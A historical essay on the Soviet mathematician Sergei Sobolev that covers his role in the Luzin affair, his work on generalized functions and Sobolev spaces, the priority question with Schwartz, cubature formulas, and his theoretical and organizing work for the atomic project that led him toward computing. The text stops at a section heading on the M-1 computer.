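# Sergei Sobolev (1908–1989): His Mathematics and His Part in Soviet Computing and Cybernetics

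## Who was Sobolev, and how did he rise in Soviet mathematics?

Sergei Lvovich Sobolev (1908–1989) was a Soviet mathematician. He introduced generalized functions, which extend calculus to objects that have no ordinary values at points, and the function spaces now called Sobolev spaces. He also worked for more than a decade on the Soviet atomic bomb, argued for computers and cybernetics, and founded the Institute of Mathematics in Novosibirsk, now named after him.

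Many of the people who have written about his life were colleagues or worked at that institute, and their dates often disagree.

| Years | Posts | Honours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1925–1929 | Student, Leningrad State University | |
| 1929–1936 | Seismological Institute, Leningrad | Corresponding member of the USSR Academy of Sciences (1933); doctorate (1934) |
| 1932–1957 | Steklov Institute, in Moscow from 1934; director 1941–1944 | Full member of the Academy and Badge of Honour (1939); Stalin Prize (1941) |
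| 1935–1960 | Moscow State University; chair of computational mathematics from 1952 | Order of the Red Banner of Labour (1954) |
| 1938–1948 | Deputy, Supreme Soviet of the USSR | |
| From 1943 to the later 1950s | Deputy head, Laboratory No. 2 (later LIPAN), the centre of the atomic project | Order of Lenin (1949); Stalin Prizes (1951, 1953); Hero of Socialist Labour (1951) |
| 1957–1983 | Director, Institute of Mathematics, Novosibirsk | Orders of Lenin (1958, 1967, 1975); Royal Society of Edinburgh (1963); Bolzano Gold Medal (1981); USSR State Prize (1983, uncertain) |
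| Mid-1980s to 1989 | Steklov Institute, Moscow | Lomonosov Gold Medal (1988) |

### Leningrad

Sobolev finished school in Leningrad in 1924, at fifteen, and entered the university in 1925. He was too young to enter university straight from school, so he studied piano at the First State Art School in between, according to Man Keung Siu's *Sergei L'vovich Sobolev*, a portrait for the International Commission on Mathematical Instruction (ICMI). *Sergei Lvovich Sobolev*, by J. J. O'Connor and E. F. Robertson in the online MacTutor history of mathematics archive, dates both his leaving school and his entering university to 1925.

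Sobolev's supervisor was Nikolai Günter, who lectured on partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's rates of change in several variables, such as position and time. According to Siu, Sobolev was in his second year when he doubted a theorem he heard in one of these lectures. On Günter's advice he looked up the original paper, found the proof wrong and constructed a counterexample, and Günter urged him to publish. A three-page paper in the Academy's *Doklady* ("Reports") for 1929, cited by Krayneva (2019) in *Academician Sergey L. Sobolev in the Soviet Atomic Project*, fits the story. Sobolev wrote it at Günter's suggestion, as a comment on N. N. Saltykov's work on first-order equations.

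Günter also held that mathematicians had to widen their idea of a solution. Classically, a solution of a partial differential equation must have every derivative in the equation at every point. Many functions that arise in physics fail this test, such as the shape of a plucked string, which has a corner where its slope jumps. The French mathematician Henri Lebesgue had suggested rebuilding the equations of mathematical physics on functions of sets, and Günter took up the suggestion. These functions assign a number to a region rather than to a point, as when we measure the heat in a block of metal. Kutateladze (2008), in *Sobolev of the Euler School*, writing from the Novosibirsk institute, calls Sobolev's interest in the question "undoubtedly due to Günter" and cites the obituary of Günter that Sobolev wrote with Vladimir Smirnov. A 1935 paper by Sobolev is better evidence, since obituaries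 tend to be generous to teachers. The paper mentions Günter's ideas and proposes admitting solutions of the wave equation that might be unbounded and have no first derivatives.

Sobolev called Smirnov his second teacher. In 1929 Smirnov and Grigorii Fikhtenholz started a seminar on functional analysis, the branch of mathematics that treats whole functions as points of a space in which one can measure size and distance. Its members studied Stefan Banach's founding book on the subject and the quantum mechanics texts of Paul Dirac and John von Neumann. Dirac calculated freely with a "delta function", which is zero everywhere except at one point and still has an integral of one. No ordinary function has both properties, and von Neumann objected in his 1932 text that such things lay outside the accepted methods of mathematics. His objection bears on what Sobolev did next.

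Leonid Kantorovich, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, belonged to the same seminar. In 1935 he published two notes on "ideal functions" that were not functions in the strict sense. Sobolev published his first note on generalized functions in the same journal that year. Kutateladze thinks it very unlikely that the two old friends were unaware of each other's notes, yet neither ever mentioned the episode. Kutateladze guesses that politics had temporarily separated them, which is reasonable given the events of 1931.

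After graduating, Sobolev joined the theoretical department that Smirnov headed at the Academy's Seismological Institute. The two men studied how waves travel through elastic ground, using functionally invariant solutions. A solution *u* of the wave equation is functionally invariant if every smooth function *f*(*u*) is also a solution. The simplest example is *u* = *x* − *ct*, because any smooth profile *f*(*x* − *ct*), which moves at speed *c* without changing shape, solves the equation. Finding such a *u* for a harder problem therefore gives a whole family of explicit solutions. O'Connor and Robertson, the MacTutor biographers, credit the method with exact formulas for the oscillations of an elastic medium and a complete theory of Rayleigh waves, which run along the surface of the ground. Sobolev went on to problems of diffraction. The two biographers say the Academy elected him a corresponding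 member in 1933, at 24, because of this work. He received his doctorate a year later, according to Math-Net.Ru's *Sobolev Sergei L'vovich*.

### The campaigns against Günter and Luzin

While Sobolev was at the Seismological Institute, a group calling itself the "Leningrad mathematical front" attacked the city's older professors. Its main target was Günter, who had led the Petrograd Mathematical Society since its revival in 1920. On 10 March 1931 thirteen people signed a declaration accusing him of idealism and of neglecting practical work, among many other things. The signers included Kantorovich, the number theorist Ivan Vinogradov, and Fikhtenholz, who ran the seminar with Smirnov. Günter had to give up his chair and wrote a letter of repentance, which his accusers also condemned.

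Sobolev and Smirnov kept out of the campaign against Günter. Kutateladze's source is a booklet of the campaign's own documents, printed in 1931, whose editors listed Smirnov among the "right-wing peacemakers" and advocates of Günter. Staying out therefore brought Smirnov public criticism at the time. It did no visible harm to Sobolev's career, since Vinogradov hired him next.

In 1932 the Academy divided its Steklov Physico-Mathematical Institute into two departments. Vinogradov took charge of mathematics and invited Sobolev to join. In 1934 the departments became separate institutes, and the mathematical one, the Steklov Institute in its present form, moved to Moscow with Sobolev on its staff. The institute was small, and Vinogradov's 1967 report to the Academy's Presidium, *On the Research and Staff Training of the Steklov Mathematical Institute*, lists Sobolev in the core that had formed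 in Leningrad, along with Nikolai Luzin, Sergei Bernstein and Lev Shnirelman. All four took part in the hearings on Luzin in 1936.

Luzin had founded the Moscow school in the theory of functions, and from 1935 he headed the Academy's mathematical group. Neretin writes in *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders* that this made him "the main mathematician of the Soviet Union". Most Moscow mathematicians thought him unfit for the position. On 3 July 1936 *Pravda* printed an unsigned article that accused him of sending his best papers abroad, claiming his pupils' results and being "an enemy in a Soviet mask". The Academy set up a special commission under its vice-president, Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, and Sobolev, aged 27, was a member. Most of the prominent accusers were Luzin's former students, including Pavel Alexandrov and Andrei Kolmogorov, but Sobolev had trained in Leningrad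 and had not been Luzin's student.

S. S. Demidov and B. V. Levshin published the shorthand record of the meetings in 1999, and the American Mathematical Society later issued an English translation. *The 1936 Luzin affair*, Smithies's review of the Russian edition, follows the commission day by day. The tone grew steadily more aggressive over the first three meetings, on 7, 9 and 11 July. Sobolev, Shnirelman and Aleksandr Khinchin attacked Luzin, and Bernstein defended him. On 11 July Sobolev raised the question of excluding Luzin from the Academy.

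This was a serious step because academicians held their title for life. Neretin explains that the charter allowed expulsion only if a member neglected his duties or harmed the Soviet state. The Academy could also hand the matter to the NKVD, the political police, according to a Mathematical Association of America review of the translation. But by the next meeting, on 13 July, the mood had changed completely. Krzhizhanovsky had apparently spoken to Stalin, who wanted more facts behind some of the accusations and a resolution in academic language. In the end, the commission gave Luzin a warning. He stayed in the Academy but lost his university post and his role in choosing new members.

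Citing the published record, Kutateladze writes in *The Tragedy of Mathematics in Russia* that Sobolev and Otto Schmidt vigorously supported the political attacks on Luzin. Kutateladze works at an institute named after Sobolev and elsewhere praises him without reserve, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate. Neretin judges the whole affair more mildly. He thinks Luzin's removal from power was good for mathematics, and that practically none of the accusers wanted him in prison or could imagine that outcome. But he also thinks they acted dangerously, since an expulsion in 1936 could have had terrible consequences in 1937, when Stalin's mass arrests began. This milder reading fits Alexandrov and Kolmogorov, whose charges Neretin classes as scientific and ethical, better than it fits Sobolev. Sobolev's ignorance of what 1937 would bring partly excuses him, but he was the one who brought up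 expulsion. Kantorovich did the opposite of Sobolev in both cases, signing against Günter and refusing to join the attack on Luzin.

### Academician and director

Krzhizhanovsky told the commission on 13 July that the Academy would hold elections that autumn, with thirty places for new full members, and that good nominations would be the best result of its work. The elections did not take place until 29 January 1939. Kutateladze lists Kolmogorov and Sobolev as the two mathematicians who became full members. Both had been on the accusing side in 1936, but the timing does not prove that their election was a reward. By 1939 Sobolev had published his main papers on generalized functions and function spaces, and Kolmogorov's reputation did not depend on the commission. Sobolev was 30 (Siu and the MacTutor biographers give his age as 31) and remained the youngest full member for years.

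By then he was also a public figure. He entered the Supreme Soviet in 1938, and at the Communist Party's congress in 1939 a girl from the Young Pioneers promised that her generation would produce mathematicians like Sobolev, pilots like Valery Chkalov and miners like Alexei Stakhanov. He joined the Party in 1940, according to an unsigned biographical notice, *Sergey Lvovich Sobolev*.

Biographers disagree about when Sobolev became director of the Steklov Institute. O'Connor and Robertson write that he was appointed in October 1941, after the institute's evacuation from Moscow, and served until February 1944. Krayneva also gives 1941 to 1944. Siu writes in the ICMI portrait that he was acting director from 1939 and was elected director in 1941. According to the unsigned notice, he was deputy until 1942 and director only after that. The year 1941 has the most support. A period as acting head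 before he received the formal title would reconcile some of these versions, but nobody documents one for 1941–42.

The institute spent the evacuation in Kazan, on the Volga (Siu mistakenly says the Caucasus). Sobolev organized the move and worked on military problems there, including the accuracy of artillery fire. The unsigned notice credits this work with extending the range of guns by up to 10 per cent without changing their design, but cites no document for the figure. He supervised the return to Moscow in the spring of 1943, and had also begun work at Laboratory No. 2 by then.

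How the directorship ended is less clear. In a private letter of December 1946, which Kutateladze prints, the mathematician Lev Pontryagin wrote that Sobolev deeply hated a colleague for pushing him out. This is academic gossip, though well informed. Pontryagin used a nickname for the colleague, but the context suggests he meant Alexandrov, Sobolev's ally against Luzin ten years before.

Sobolev again headed a department at the Steklov Institute until 1957, when he left for Novosibirsk. Vinogradov still resented this in 1967, when he told the Presidium that Sobolev had left the department of partial differential equations without an academician or corresponding member, whereas other departing heads had trained successors. He added that Sobolev had recently agreed to direct the remaining staff, without pay, when he visited Moscow.

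Sources disagree about the dates of his honours. Some accounts say he won Stalin Prizes in 1937 and 1939, but those are the years of the papers that the prize recognized. He received it in 1941, when it was first presented. Two more Stalin Prizes, in 1951 and 1953, and the title of Hero of Socialist Labour rewarded his atomic work. Some biographies date the title to January 1952, but the unsigned notice cites the closed decree of 8 December 1951, which settles the year. It is less clear whether he also won a USSR State Prize in 1983, as some lists state. O'Connor and Robertson count three State Prizes in all, and his three Stalin Prizes, which were later renamed State Prizes, already account for that total.

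Sobolev received most of his recognition abroad after the secret work. He gave an invited address at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Edinburgh in 1958, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh made him a fellow in 1963. The French Académie des Sciences and the Accademia dei Lincei in Rome also elected him. He was a vice-president of the International Commission on Mathematical Instruction from 1967 to 1970, and he received the Bolzano Gold Medal in 1981.

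The Soviet Academy gave its highest award, the 1988 Lomonosov Gold Medal, to Sobolev and the French mathematician Jean Leray, who had worked on generalized solutions at about the same time. The title of Olga Oleinik's article on the two winners in the magazine *Priroda* confirms the year, though Siu gives it as 1989. Sobolev died in Moscow on 3 January 1989.

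## What did Sobolev add to mathematics?

Sobolev's best-known ideas grew out of the wave problems he had worked on at the Seismological Institute. The simplest wave equation describes a vibrating string:

∂²*u*/∂*t*² = *a*² ∂²*u*/∂*x*²

Here *u*(*x*, *t*) is the displacement of the string at position *x* and time *t*, and *a* is the speed of the waves. The solutions have the form *f*(*x* − *at*) + *g*(*x* + *at*), with one profile travelling each way. The formula makes sense for any *f* and *g*, but the equation uses their second derivatives, and a wave with a corner, like the plucked string, has no second derivative there. In the 18th century, Jean d'Alembert would not count such waves as solutions, while Leonhard Euler thought the definition of a solution should follow the physics.

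In June 1934 Sobolev proposed a way to admit them, in a talk to a mathematical congress in Leningrad. He counted a function as a generalized solution if ordinary, twice-differentiable solutions came arbitrarily close to it, with closeness measured by the integral of the absolute difference. The historian Adolf Yushkevich, whose article Kantor translates in *Mathématiques d’Est en Ouest, théorie et pratique*, traces the theory of generalized functions back to this talk. But Sobolev's definition covered only the wave equation. By July 1935 he had a new definition of the derivative, which works for any linear equation with smooth coefficients.

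### Weak derivatives and generalized functions

The definition rests on integration by parts. Let *φ* be a test function on the interval (−1, 1), meaning a smooth function that is zero near both ends. If *f* has an ordinary continuous derivative, then

∫ *f*′*φ* d*x* = −∫ *f* *φ*′ d*x*

If *f* is smooth, integration by parts gives ∫ *f*′*φ* d*x* = −∫ *f* *φ*′ d*x* for every test function *φ*. There are no boundary terms, because *φ* vanishes at the ends of the interval. The right-hand side does not involve the derivative of *f*, so it makes sense even when *f* has none. A function *g* is therefore called the weak derivative of *f* if ∫ *gφ* d*x* = −∫ *f* *φ*′ d*x* for every test function *φ*.

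Take *f*(*x*) = |*x*|, which has a corner at zero. Splitting the integral there and integrating each half by parts gives

∫ |*x*| *φ*′ d*x* = ∫₋₁⁰ *φ* d*x* − ∫₀¹ *φ* d*x*

The weak derivative *g* must therefore be the sign function, which is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. Its value at zero does not matter, since a single point does not affect an integral.

Repeating the step for the sign function gives

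−∫ sgn(*x*) *φ*′ d*x* = ∫₋₁⁰ *φ*′ d*x* − ∫₀¹ *φ*′ d*x* = 2*φ*(0)

No ordinary function *g* satisfies ∫ *gφ* d*x* = 2*φ*(0) for every test function *φ*. Because the equation must hold for test functions that vanish near zero, *g* would have to be zero away from *x* = 0, and then the integral would always be zero. The rule that assigns 2*φ*(0) to each *φ* is twice the Dirac delta.

Sobolev accepted such rules as mathematical objects in their own right. A generalized function assigns a number to each test function, linearly and continuously. An ordinary function *f* becomes a generalized function by assigning ∫ *fφ* d*x* to each test function *φ*. The derivative of a generalized function assigns to *φ* the negative of the number that the original assigns to *φ*′, so every generalized function has derivatives of all orders. This settles the old dispute in Euler's favour, because *f*(*x* − *at*)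 + *g*(*x* + *at*) then solves the wave equation for all locally integrable *f* and *g*, as the Novosibirsk mathematician Yurii Reshetnyak notes in his introduction to the *Selected Works of S.L. Sobolev* (2006).

### The Cauchy problem

Sobolev wanted these objects in order to prove that the Cauchy problem has a solution for waves whose speed varies from place to place. The problem is to determine a wave's future from its shape and velocity at time zero. He already had a formula for the solution, but to derive it he had to assume that a solution existed. He outlined the proof in a short *Doklady* note of 1935 and gave it in full the next year, in *Méthode nouvelle à résoudre le problème de Cauchy pour les équations linéaires*.

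He first turned the initial conditions into part of the equation. Suppose a string starts with shape *u*₀ and velocity *u*₁. Let *U* equal the wave after time zero and equal zero before it. *U* jumps at time zero, and its generalized derivatives include the jump:

∂²*U*/∂*t*² − *a*² ∂²*U*/∂*x*² = *u*₁(*x*) *δ*(*t*) + *u*₀(*x*) *δ*′(*t*)

The right-hand side is a sudden impulse at time zero. The only condition left is that *U* is zero beforehand.

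The next step is to move the derivatives onto the test functions. Write the equation as *LU* = *F*, where *F* is the impulse, and let *L*\* be the operator that integration by parts produces from *L*. The equation then means that *U* assigns to *L*\**ψ* the same number that *F* assigns to *ψ*. To find the number that *U* assigns to some *φ*, one solves *L*\**ψ* = *φ* backwards in time and applies *F* to the result. This equation is much easier to solve because *φ* is smooth, and solving it shows that *U* exists and is unique. The function *ψ* may stay non-zero in the distant past, so it is not strictly a test function, but this doesn't affect the calculation because *F* is zero there. Reshetnyak lists this freedom to vary where the functions may be non-zero among the lasting ideas of the two papers.

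Sobolev treated existence and smoothness as separate questions, in an order that was new. He first proved that a generalized solution exists, using a space large enough to make the proof easy, and then asked when that solution is an ordinary, twice-differentiable function.

### Sobolev spaces and the embedding theorem

To answer the question about smoothness, Sobolev needed to measure functions and their weak derivatives together. The Sobolev space *W*ₚˡ contains the functions whose weak derivatives up to order *l* are themselves functions, with a finite integral when raised to the power *p* in absolute value. Kutateladze (2008), in *Sobolev and Schwartz*, gives the norm, or size, of such a function as

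‖*f*‖ = (∫ |*f*|ᵖ d*x*)^(1/*p*) + Σ (∫ |*Df*|ᵖ d*x*)^(1/*p*)

where the sum runs over all derivatives *Df* of order exactly *l*. For |*x*| on (−1, 1) with *l* = 1 and *p* = 2, the first term is the square root of ∫ *x*² d*x* = 2/3. The second is the square root of ∫ 1 d*x* = 2. The norm is √(2/3) + √2, or about 2.23. With *l* = 2 the function drops out of the space, because its second derivative is a delta.

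These spaces are complete, which means that a sequence whose members get ever closer to one another has a limit in the space. The space of continuously differentiable functions with the same norm is not complete. For example, the smooth functions √(*x*² + *ε*²) approach |*x*| in the norm as *ε* shrinks, but |*x*| has a corner, so it is not continuously differentiable. Completeness matters because many existence proofs construct a solution as the limit of approximations. In 1974 Sobolev compared generalized functions to the real numbers, which fill the gaps between the rationals.

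Embedding theorems show that functions in one space also belong to another. The simplest one concerns functions defined on a bounded region of *n*-dimensional space with a reasonably regular boundary. If *lp* > *n*, every function in *W*ₚˡ is continuous (after changing its values on a set too small to affect integrals), and its largest absolute value is at most a fixed multiple of its norm.

On an interval with *l* = 1 and *p* = 2, the condition holds, since *lp* = 2 and *n* = 1. The difference *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*) is the integral of *f*′ between the two points, which is at most √|*x* − *y*| times the square root of ∫ *f*′² d*x*, so *f* takes nearby values at nearby points. In the plane, the same *l* and *p* give *lp* = *n* = 2, and the theorem no longer applies. For example, the function ln ln(1/*r*) is defined on a disc of radius 1/e, where *r* is the distance from the centre. The integral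 of its squared gradient is 2π, so it belongs to *W*₂¹, but it grows without limit towards the centre.

Sobolev also covered the case *lp* ≤ *n*. The function need not be continuous, but it has a finite integral when raised to any power below *np*/(*n* − *lp*), or to any power at all if *lp* = *n*. In three dimensions, for example, this holds for every power below 6 if the function's first derivatives are square-integrable. *Imbedding theorems*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, credits V. I. Kondrashov and V. P. Il'in with completing the fundamental theorem.

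These results can show that a generalized solution is also a classical one. For example, suppose a generalized solution of a second-order equation in three dimensions has square-integrable weak derivatives up to order four. Its second derivatives then belong to *W*₂², and since 2 × 2 > 3, they are continuous, so the solution is classical.

Sobolev published the embedding theorem in *Sur un théorème d'analyse fonctionnelle* (1938), under the French spelling Soboleff. He collected this work in *Some Applications of Functional Analysis in Mathematical Physics*, which Leningrad University published in 1950 and the American Mathematical Society published in translation in 1963. Kantor writes that Sobolev had time for the book because he was in hospital with a broken leg.

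### Sobolev or Schwartz?

The French mathematician Laurent Schwartz arrived at generalized functions about ten years after Sobolev. He first described them in November 1944 as convolution operators, which combine a function with shifted copies of another. By February 1945 he had defined them as continuous linear functionals on test functions, much as Sobolev had. He called them distributions, won the Fields Medal for them in 1950 and published a two-volume treatise on them in 1950–51.

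Jean Leray and Israel Gelfand both gave Sobolev priority for generalized functions. In a 1967 report recommending Sobolev to the French Academy of Sciences, which Kutateladze quotes, Leray wrote that without Sobolev someone in France would have made the discovery by 1950, and mathematics would have been only 15 years late. The same report credits Schwartz with the Fourier theory of distributions. Gelfand, who wrote the standard multi-volume work on the subject with his students, said that Sobolev had introduced generalized functions in their "explicit and now generally accepted form". He said that Schwartz systematized the theory, based it on topological vector spaces, proved far-reaching results and made the subject popular within two or three years.

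In a 1991 article about Kantorovich, Gelfand called him the first to understand the importance of generalized functions. According to Kutateladze, Kantorovich's two 1935 notes on "ideal functions" do contain generalized derivatives, for periodic functions. But they appeared in the fourth volume of *Doklady* for that year, and Sobolev's note was in the third. Gelfand's earlier statement is also more careful, since he wrote it as a preface to the theory and not as a tribute to a colleague.

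Schwartz and François Trèves both argued that Sobolev stopped short of a general theory of distributions. In his 1997 autobiography, Schwartz called the Cauchy theorem one of the most beautiful applications of distributions, but he thought that Sobolev "did not fully understand the importance of his discovery" and had done nothing more with it after 1936. Trèves made a similar argument in *Laurent Schwartz (1915–2002)*, an obituary he wrote with Pisier and Yor. He acknowledged that Sobolev had come closer to the general definition than anyone else in the 1930s. But he objected that Sobolev used test functions with only a fixed number *m* of derivatives, did not mention Dirac's delta or convolution, made no link with the Fourier transform and did not build on his discoveries.

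The objection about *m* is correct but of limited importance. Differentiating one of Sobolev's functionals raises *m* by one, so the result belongs to a different space. Schwartz used infinitely differentiable test functions, which gave him a single space that differentiation never leaves. This space also contains new objects, such as the infinite sum *δ*(*x* − 1) + *δ*′(*x* − 2) + *δ*″(*x* − 3) + …, which is a distribution on the whole line although no single *m* is large enough for it. On any bounded interval, some finite *m* is always enough, and most applications need no more. Schwartz's choice was not obvious at the time. Trèves reports that Henri Cartan tried to talk him out of it, calling infinitely differentiable test functions "too freakish". Sobolev's version also had its own uses. According to the mathematician V. S. Vladimirov, quoted by Kutateladze, Nikolai Bogolyubov based his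 axioms for quantum field theory on Sobolev's finite-order classes after a conversation with him.

Trèves complained that Sobolev never mentioned the delta function. Kutateladze replies that the delta obviously belongs to every one of Sobolev's spaces, which is true but shows only that the theory covers it. Reshetnyak's account of the Cauchy proof is a better answer, because in it Sobolev turns initial conditions into delta-type sources. Reshetnyak also lists smoothing generalized functions by convolution among the ideas of 1935–36, and Trèves himself describes Sobolev smoothing test functions this way. Trèves is right about the Fourier transform. Sobolev credited that part of the theory to Schwartz in 1974, and used it in his later work.

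Kutateladze also complains that Sobolev's critics ignore the 1950 book, but the 1938 paper is stronger evidence against them. Trèves writes that "only after the war does he invent the Sobolev spaces", but the journal record shows that the editors received the paper on 5 June 1938. Its embedding theorem needs spaces to embed, so Sobolev must have had them by then. Trèves himself cites the paper a few sentences earlier. The 1989 obituary that MacTutor quotes also dates the spaces to the 1930s. Trèves may have been thinking of the 1950 book, but his date is wrong by at least seven years. The paper also counts against Schwartz's claim that Sobolev did nothing further after 1936, since the spaces depend on the generalized derivative. Sobolev did not, however, develop generalized functions as a subject in their own right. Kantor blames his secret work for this, but that work began only in 1943.

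It is less certain that Schwartz worked independently. Trèves considers it obvious that Schwartz had not read Sobolev's papers, given the war and Western ignorance of Soviet mathematics. Kantor doubts this, pointing out that Jacques Hadamard, Schwartz's great-uncle, knew Sobolev and subscribed to the main Soviet journals. Kantor also reports that in the 1980s Leray told Sobolev he had discussed the 1936 paper with Schwartz before the war. But Kantor heard this from Sobolev's grandson, so it is a family recollection of a conversation about events some fifty years earlier. Another witness told Kantor that Schwartz talked constantly about Sobolev in his Paris lectures of January 1946. Schwartz had arrived at his own definition almost a year before those lectures, so this does not show where he got it.

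In an interview, Schwartz quoted the historian Moses Finley, who wrote that the Greeks discovered democracy just as Columbus, and not some Viking, discovered America. Kantor reads this as casting Sobolev as the Viking and calls the comparison unjustified. The comparison does fit how most Western mathematicians learned about distributions, which was from Schwartz, but not Sobolev spaces, which came into general use under Sobolev's own name.

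### Rotating fluids and cubature formulas

During the 1940s Sobolev applied the same methods to rotating fluids, prompted by military problems. In 1943 he studied a spinning top with a liquid-filled cavity, in a paper that he could not publish until 1960. He reduced the question of stability to the sign of a quadratic expression that depends on the shell and the fluid. If the expression is always positive, the motion is stable. If it can take either sign, the motion can be unstable. A related paper of 1954 dealt with small oscillations of a rotating fluid, and led to what mathematicians now call the Sobolev equation:

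Δ(∂²*u*/∂*t*²) + ∂²*u*/∂*z*² = *f*

Here Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in space. Because Δ acts on the highest time derivative, one cannot simply solve for that derivative and step forward in time. Henri Poincaré had encountered equations of this kind in 1885, but Sobolev's paper was one of the first thorough studies of them.

His main later work was on cubature formulas, which estimate a multidimensional integral by a weighted sum of the function's values at finitely many points. He published on them from 1961 to 1985, and his book *Introduction to the Theory of Cubature Formulas* appeared in 1974. Mathematicians traditionally judged a cubature formula by the highest degree of polynomial that it integrated exactly. Sobolev instead chose a space of functions and judged the formula by its largest error over all functions in that space up to a given size.

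The interval [0, 1] shows the difference. Consider functions with ∫ *f*′² d*x* ≤ 1, and compare two rules that each use two values. One averages *f*(0) and *f*(1), and the other averages *f*(1/4) and *f*(3/4). Both are exact for straight lines and fail for *x*², so the traditional test ranks them equally. To find the worst error of the first rule, integrate by parts:

∫ *f* d*x* − ½[*f*(0) + *f*(1)] = −∫ (*x* − ½) *f*′ d*x*

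The integral ∫ (*x* − ½)² d*x* is 1/12, so the right-hand side is at most √(1/12), or about 0.289, in absolute value. It reaches this bound when *f*′ is proportional to *x* − ½, so this is the worst error. For the second rule, the factor multiplying *f*′ is *x* up to the first node, *x* − ½ between the nodes and *x* − 1 after the second. The integral of its square is 1/48, so the worst error is √(1/48), or about 0.144. Moving the nodes inwards halves the worst error without adding any nodes.

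This approach connects cubature with Sobolev's earlier work. A cubature rule uses values at points, so the functions must have definite values there, and the embedding theorem shows which spaces guarantee this. For functions of *n* variables with *m* square-integrable derivatives, the condition is 2*m* > *n*. The rule's error is a generalized function, the integral over the region minus a weighted sum of deltas at the nodes. Sobolev found the function for which a rule is least accurate by solving a partial differential equation with this error as its source.

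For practical use he favoured nodes on a regular lattice. The weights are equal except in a layer near the boundary, where they need adjusting. Finding the adjusted weights means solving a few systems of linear equations whose size depends on *m*, not on the number of nodes. Gennadii Demidenko and Vladimir Vaskevich, who edited the *Selected Works*, explain that the worst error shrinks like *h*ᵐ, where *h* is the lattice spacing. In three dimensions with *m* = 2, halving the spacing takes about eight times as many nodes and cuts the worst error to about a quarter. A theorem of Nikolai Bakhvalov implies that even the best placement of the same number of nodes could reduce this error by at most a constant factor. Finding that placement would also mean solving large systems of nonlinear equations.

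Sobolev proved that, for certain classes of infinitely differentiable periodic functions, the error of lattice rules falls exponentially as the spacing shrinks. He also looked for the exact weights that minimize the error on a given lattice. In one dimension, these weights depend on the roots of the Euler–Frobenius polynomials, and his last series of papers was about these roots.

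## How did the atomic project lead him to computers?

In March 1943 Sobolev became a deputy to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led Laboratory No. 2. He left no memoirs of his work there, so the best evidence is the project's papers, which the Russian authorities began to declassify in the second half of the 1990s. Krayneva has used them to trace what he did.

At first the laboratory could do little except calculate, so a mathematician who knew the equations of physics was useful straight away. Kurchatov and the physicist Isaak Kikoin wrote in a report of August 1945, which Kutateladze quotes, that the laboratory had started without premises, equipment, staff or uranium. They said its people had therefore mostly studied secret material about foreign research and checked it by calculation.

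Uranium can be used in a bomb only after enrichment, which raises its share of the rare isotope uranium-235. One method is gas diffusion, in which a uranium gas passes repeatedly through porous barriers. Late in 1942 Kurchatov had learned from intelligence reports that British scientists thought diffusion the most promising method for large-scale production. Soviet physicists had hardly studied it. Kikoin took charge of the diffusion work, the engineer I. N. Voznesensky of the machinery, and Sobolev of theory and calculation.

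Sobolev also did a lot of organizing. In early 1944 he went to Leningrad with Kikoin, Voznesensky and the physicist Abram Alikhanov to find out which physicists had survived the siege and which factories could build equipment. On their advice the government opened a branch of the laboratory there in March, and Sobolev spent May to July in the city. He did not yet have free access to the intelligence files. Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project for Stalin, let him read the papers on diffusion in January 1946 and the rest in 1947, after Kurchatov asked on his behalf.

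The diffusion plant, Combine No. 813, was in the Urals. Sobolev did the theoretical calculations for the automatic control of its processes, and engineers began designing the control system in August 1946. When the first machines started up in 1948, they lost large amounts of material that the designers had not allowed for. That October Sobolev calculated the plant's output with these losses included and found that it would produce very little uranium-235 unless the engineers took special measures.

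He also led a closed seminar at Laboratory No. 2, which coordinated the project's theoretical work and checked that people completed their assignments. Its members included the physicists Lev Landau, Igor Tamm, Vladimir Fock and Yulii Khariton, and the mathematicians Ivan Petrovsky and Andrey Tikhonov. In Krayneva's view, these duties show that Sobolev was much more than the project's calculator. The papers support this view, although this work is connected with computers through the calculations.

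The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, used plutonium, so the uranium plant remained under pressure. A government decree of 1 December 1949 put Sobolev in charge of theoretical calculations at the plant's central laboratory and, with Kurchatov's consent, required him to spend at least half his working time there. He was a professor in Moscow throughout. In a magazine version of his essay, Kutateladze quotes one of Sobolev's daughters, who remembered meetings at three in the morning, because Stalin liked to work at night. She also remembered the children walking on tiptoe while their father slept.

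### Calculation by hand

For most of the 1940s, people did the project's computing. In the same magazine article, the mathematician M. D. Ramazanov describes rooms full of young women at desks, each with a daily quota of arithmetical operations and no idea what the results were for. He compares Sobolev to a marshal who divided a problem into parts, which his "generals" and "colonels" divided further until the work at each desk was simple.

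Mistakes were technically and politically dangerous, so at least three people did every calculation independently, according to Prokhorov (2020) in *Sergei Sobolev*. This at least tripled the labour. In June 1948 the government ordered the Academy to enlarge the calculating department of the Steklov Institute and to set up groups elsewhere, including one under Kantorovich in Leningrad. By the end of the decade, Prokhorov writes, about 80 per cent of the institute's staff worked in the department.

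The mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, who was responsible for this work, saw that hiring more people could not continue indefinitely. On 6 July 1949, at a closed meeting of the Academy's technical division, he attacked the new Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Engineering for having no plans to build general-purpose electronic computers. Most speakers disagreed that these should be the priority. Sobolev attended by special invitation, and Prokhorov dates his enthusiasm for computers to this meeting but quotes nothing he said there. Sobolev had good reason to agree with Keldysh, since he had spent six years dividing up calculations for people to do by hand.

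The mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev, who later worked with Sobolev in Siberia, became the institute's director in 1950. Gerovitch (2001) reports in *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* that Lavrentyev told his staff that September that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans. Gerovitch also shows that nuclear weapons, missiles and missile defence used so much of the Soviet Union's computing capacity that little remained for civilian work. A mathematician outside these programmes was unlikely to get to use an electronic computer in the early 1950s.

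In May 1951 a decree on one design for a hydrogen bomb set up a mathematical section, No. 7, under the atomic project's scientific and technical council. Keldysh chaired it, and its members included Sobolev, Petrovsky and Tikhonov. The section supervised the design of high-speed computing machines and the methods for using them, and reviewed the plans of the organizations that calculated for the project. In the spring of 1952 another decree assigned machines and calculating bureaus to three buildings in Moscow. Sobolev ran one of the six bureaus.

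The work also changed his idea of what mathematics was for. In the 1930s he had made his name by proving that solutions exist. Kutateladze writes that in the atomic project he came to see that a reasonable solution delivered on time often matters more than a proof of existence. Prokhorov says the same, but his wording is so close to Kutateladze's that he probably took it from there, and neither quotes Sobolev. The view does fit Sobolev's later work, in which he favoured cubature formulas that were easy to compute over slightly more accurate ones.

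### The M-1

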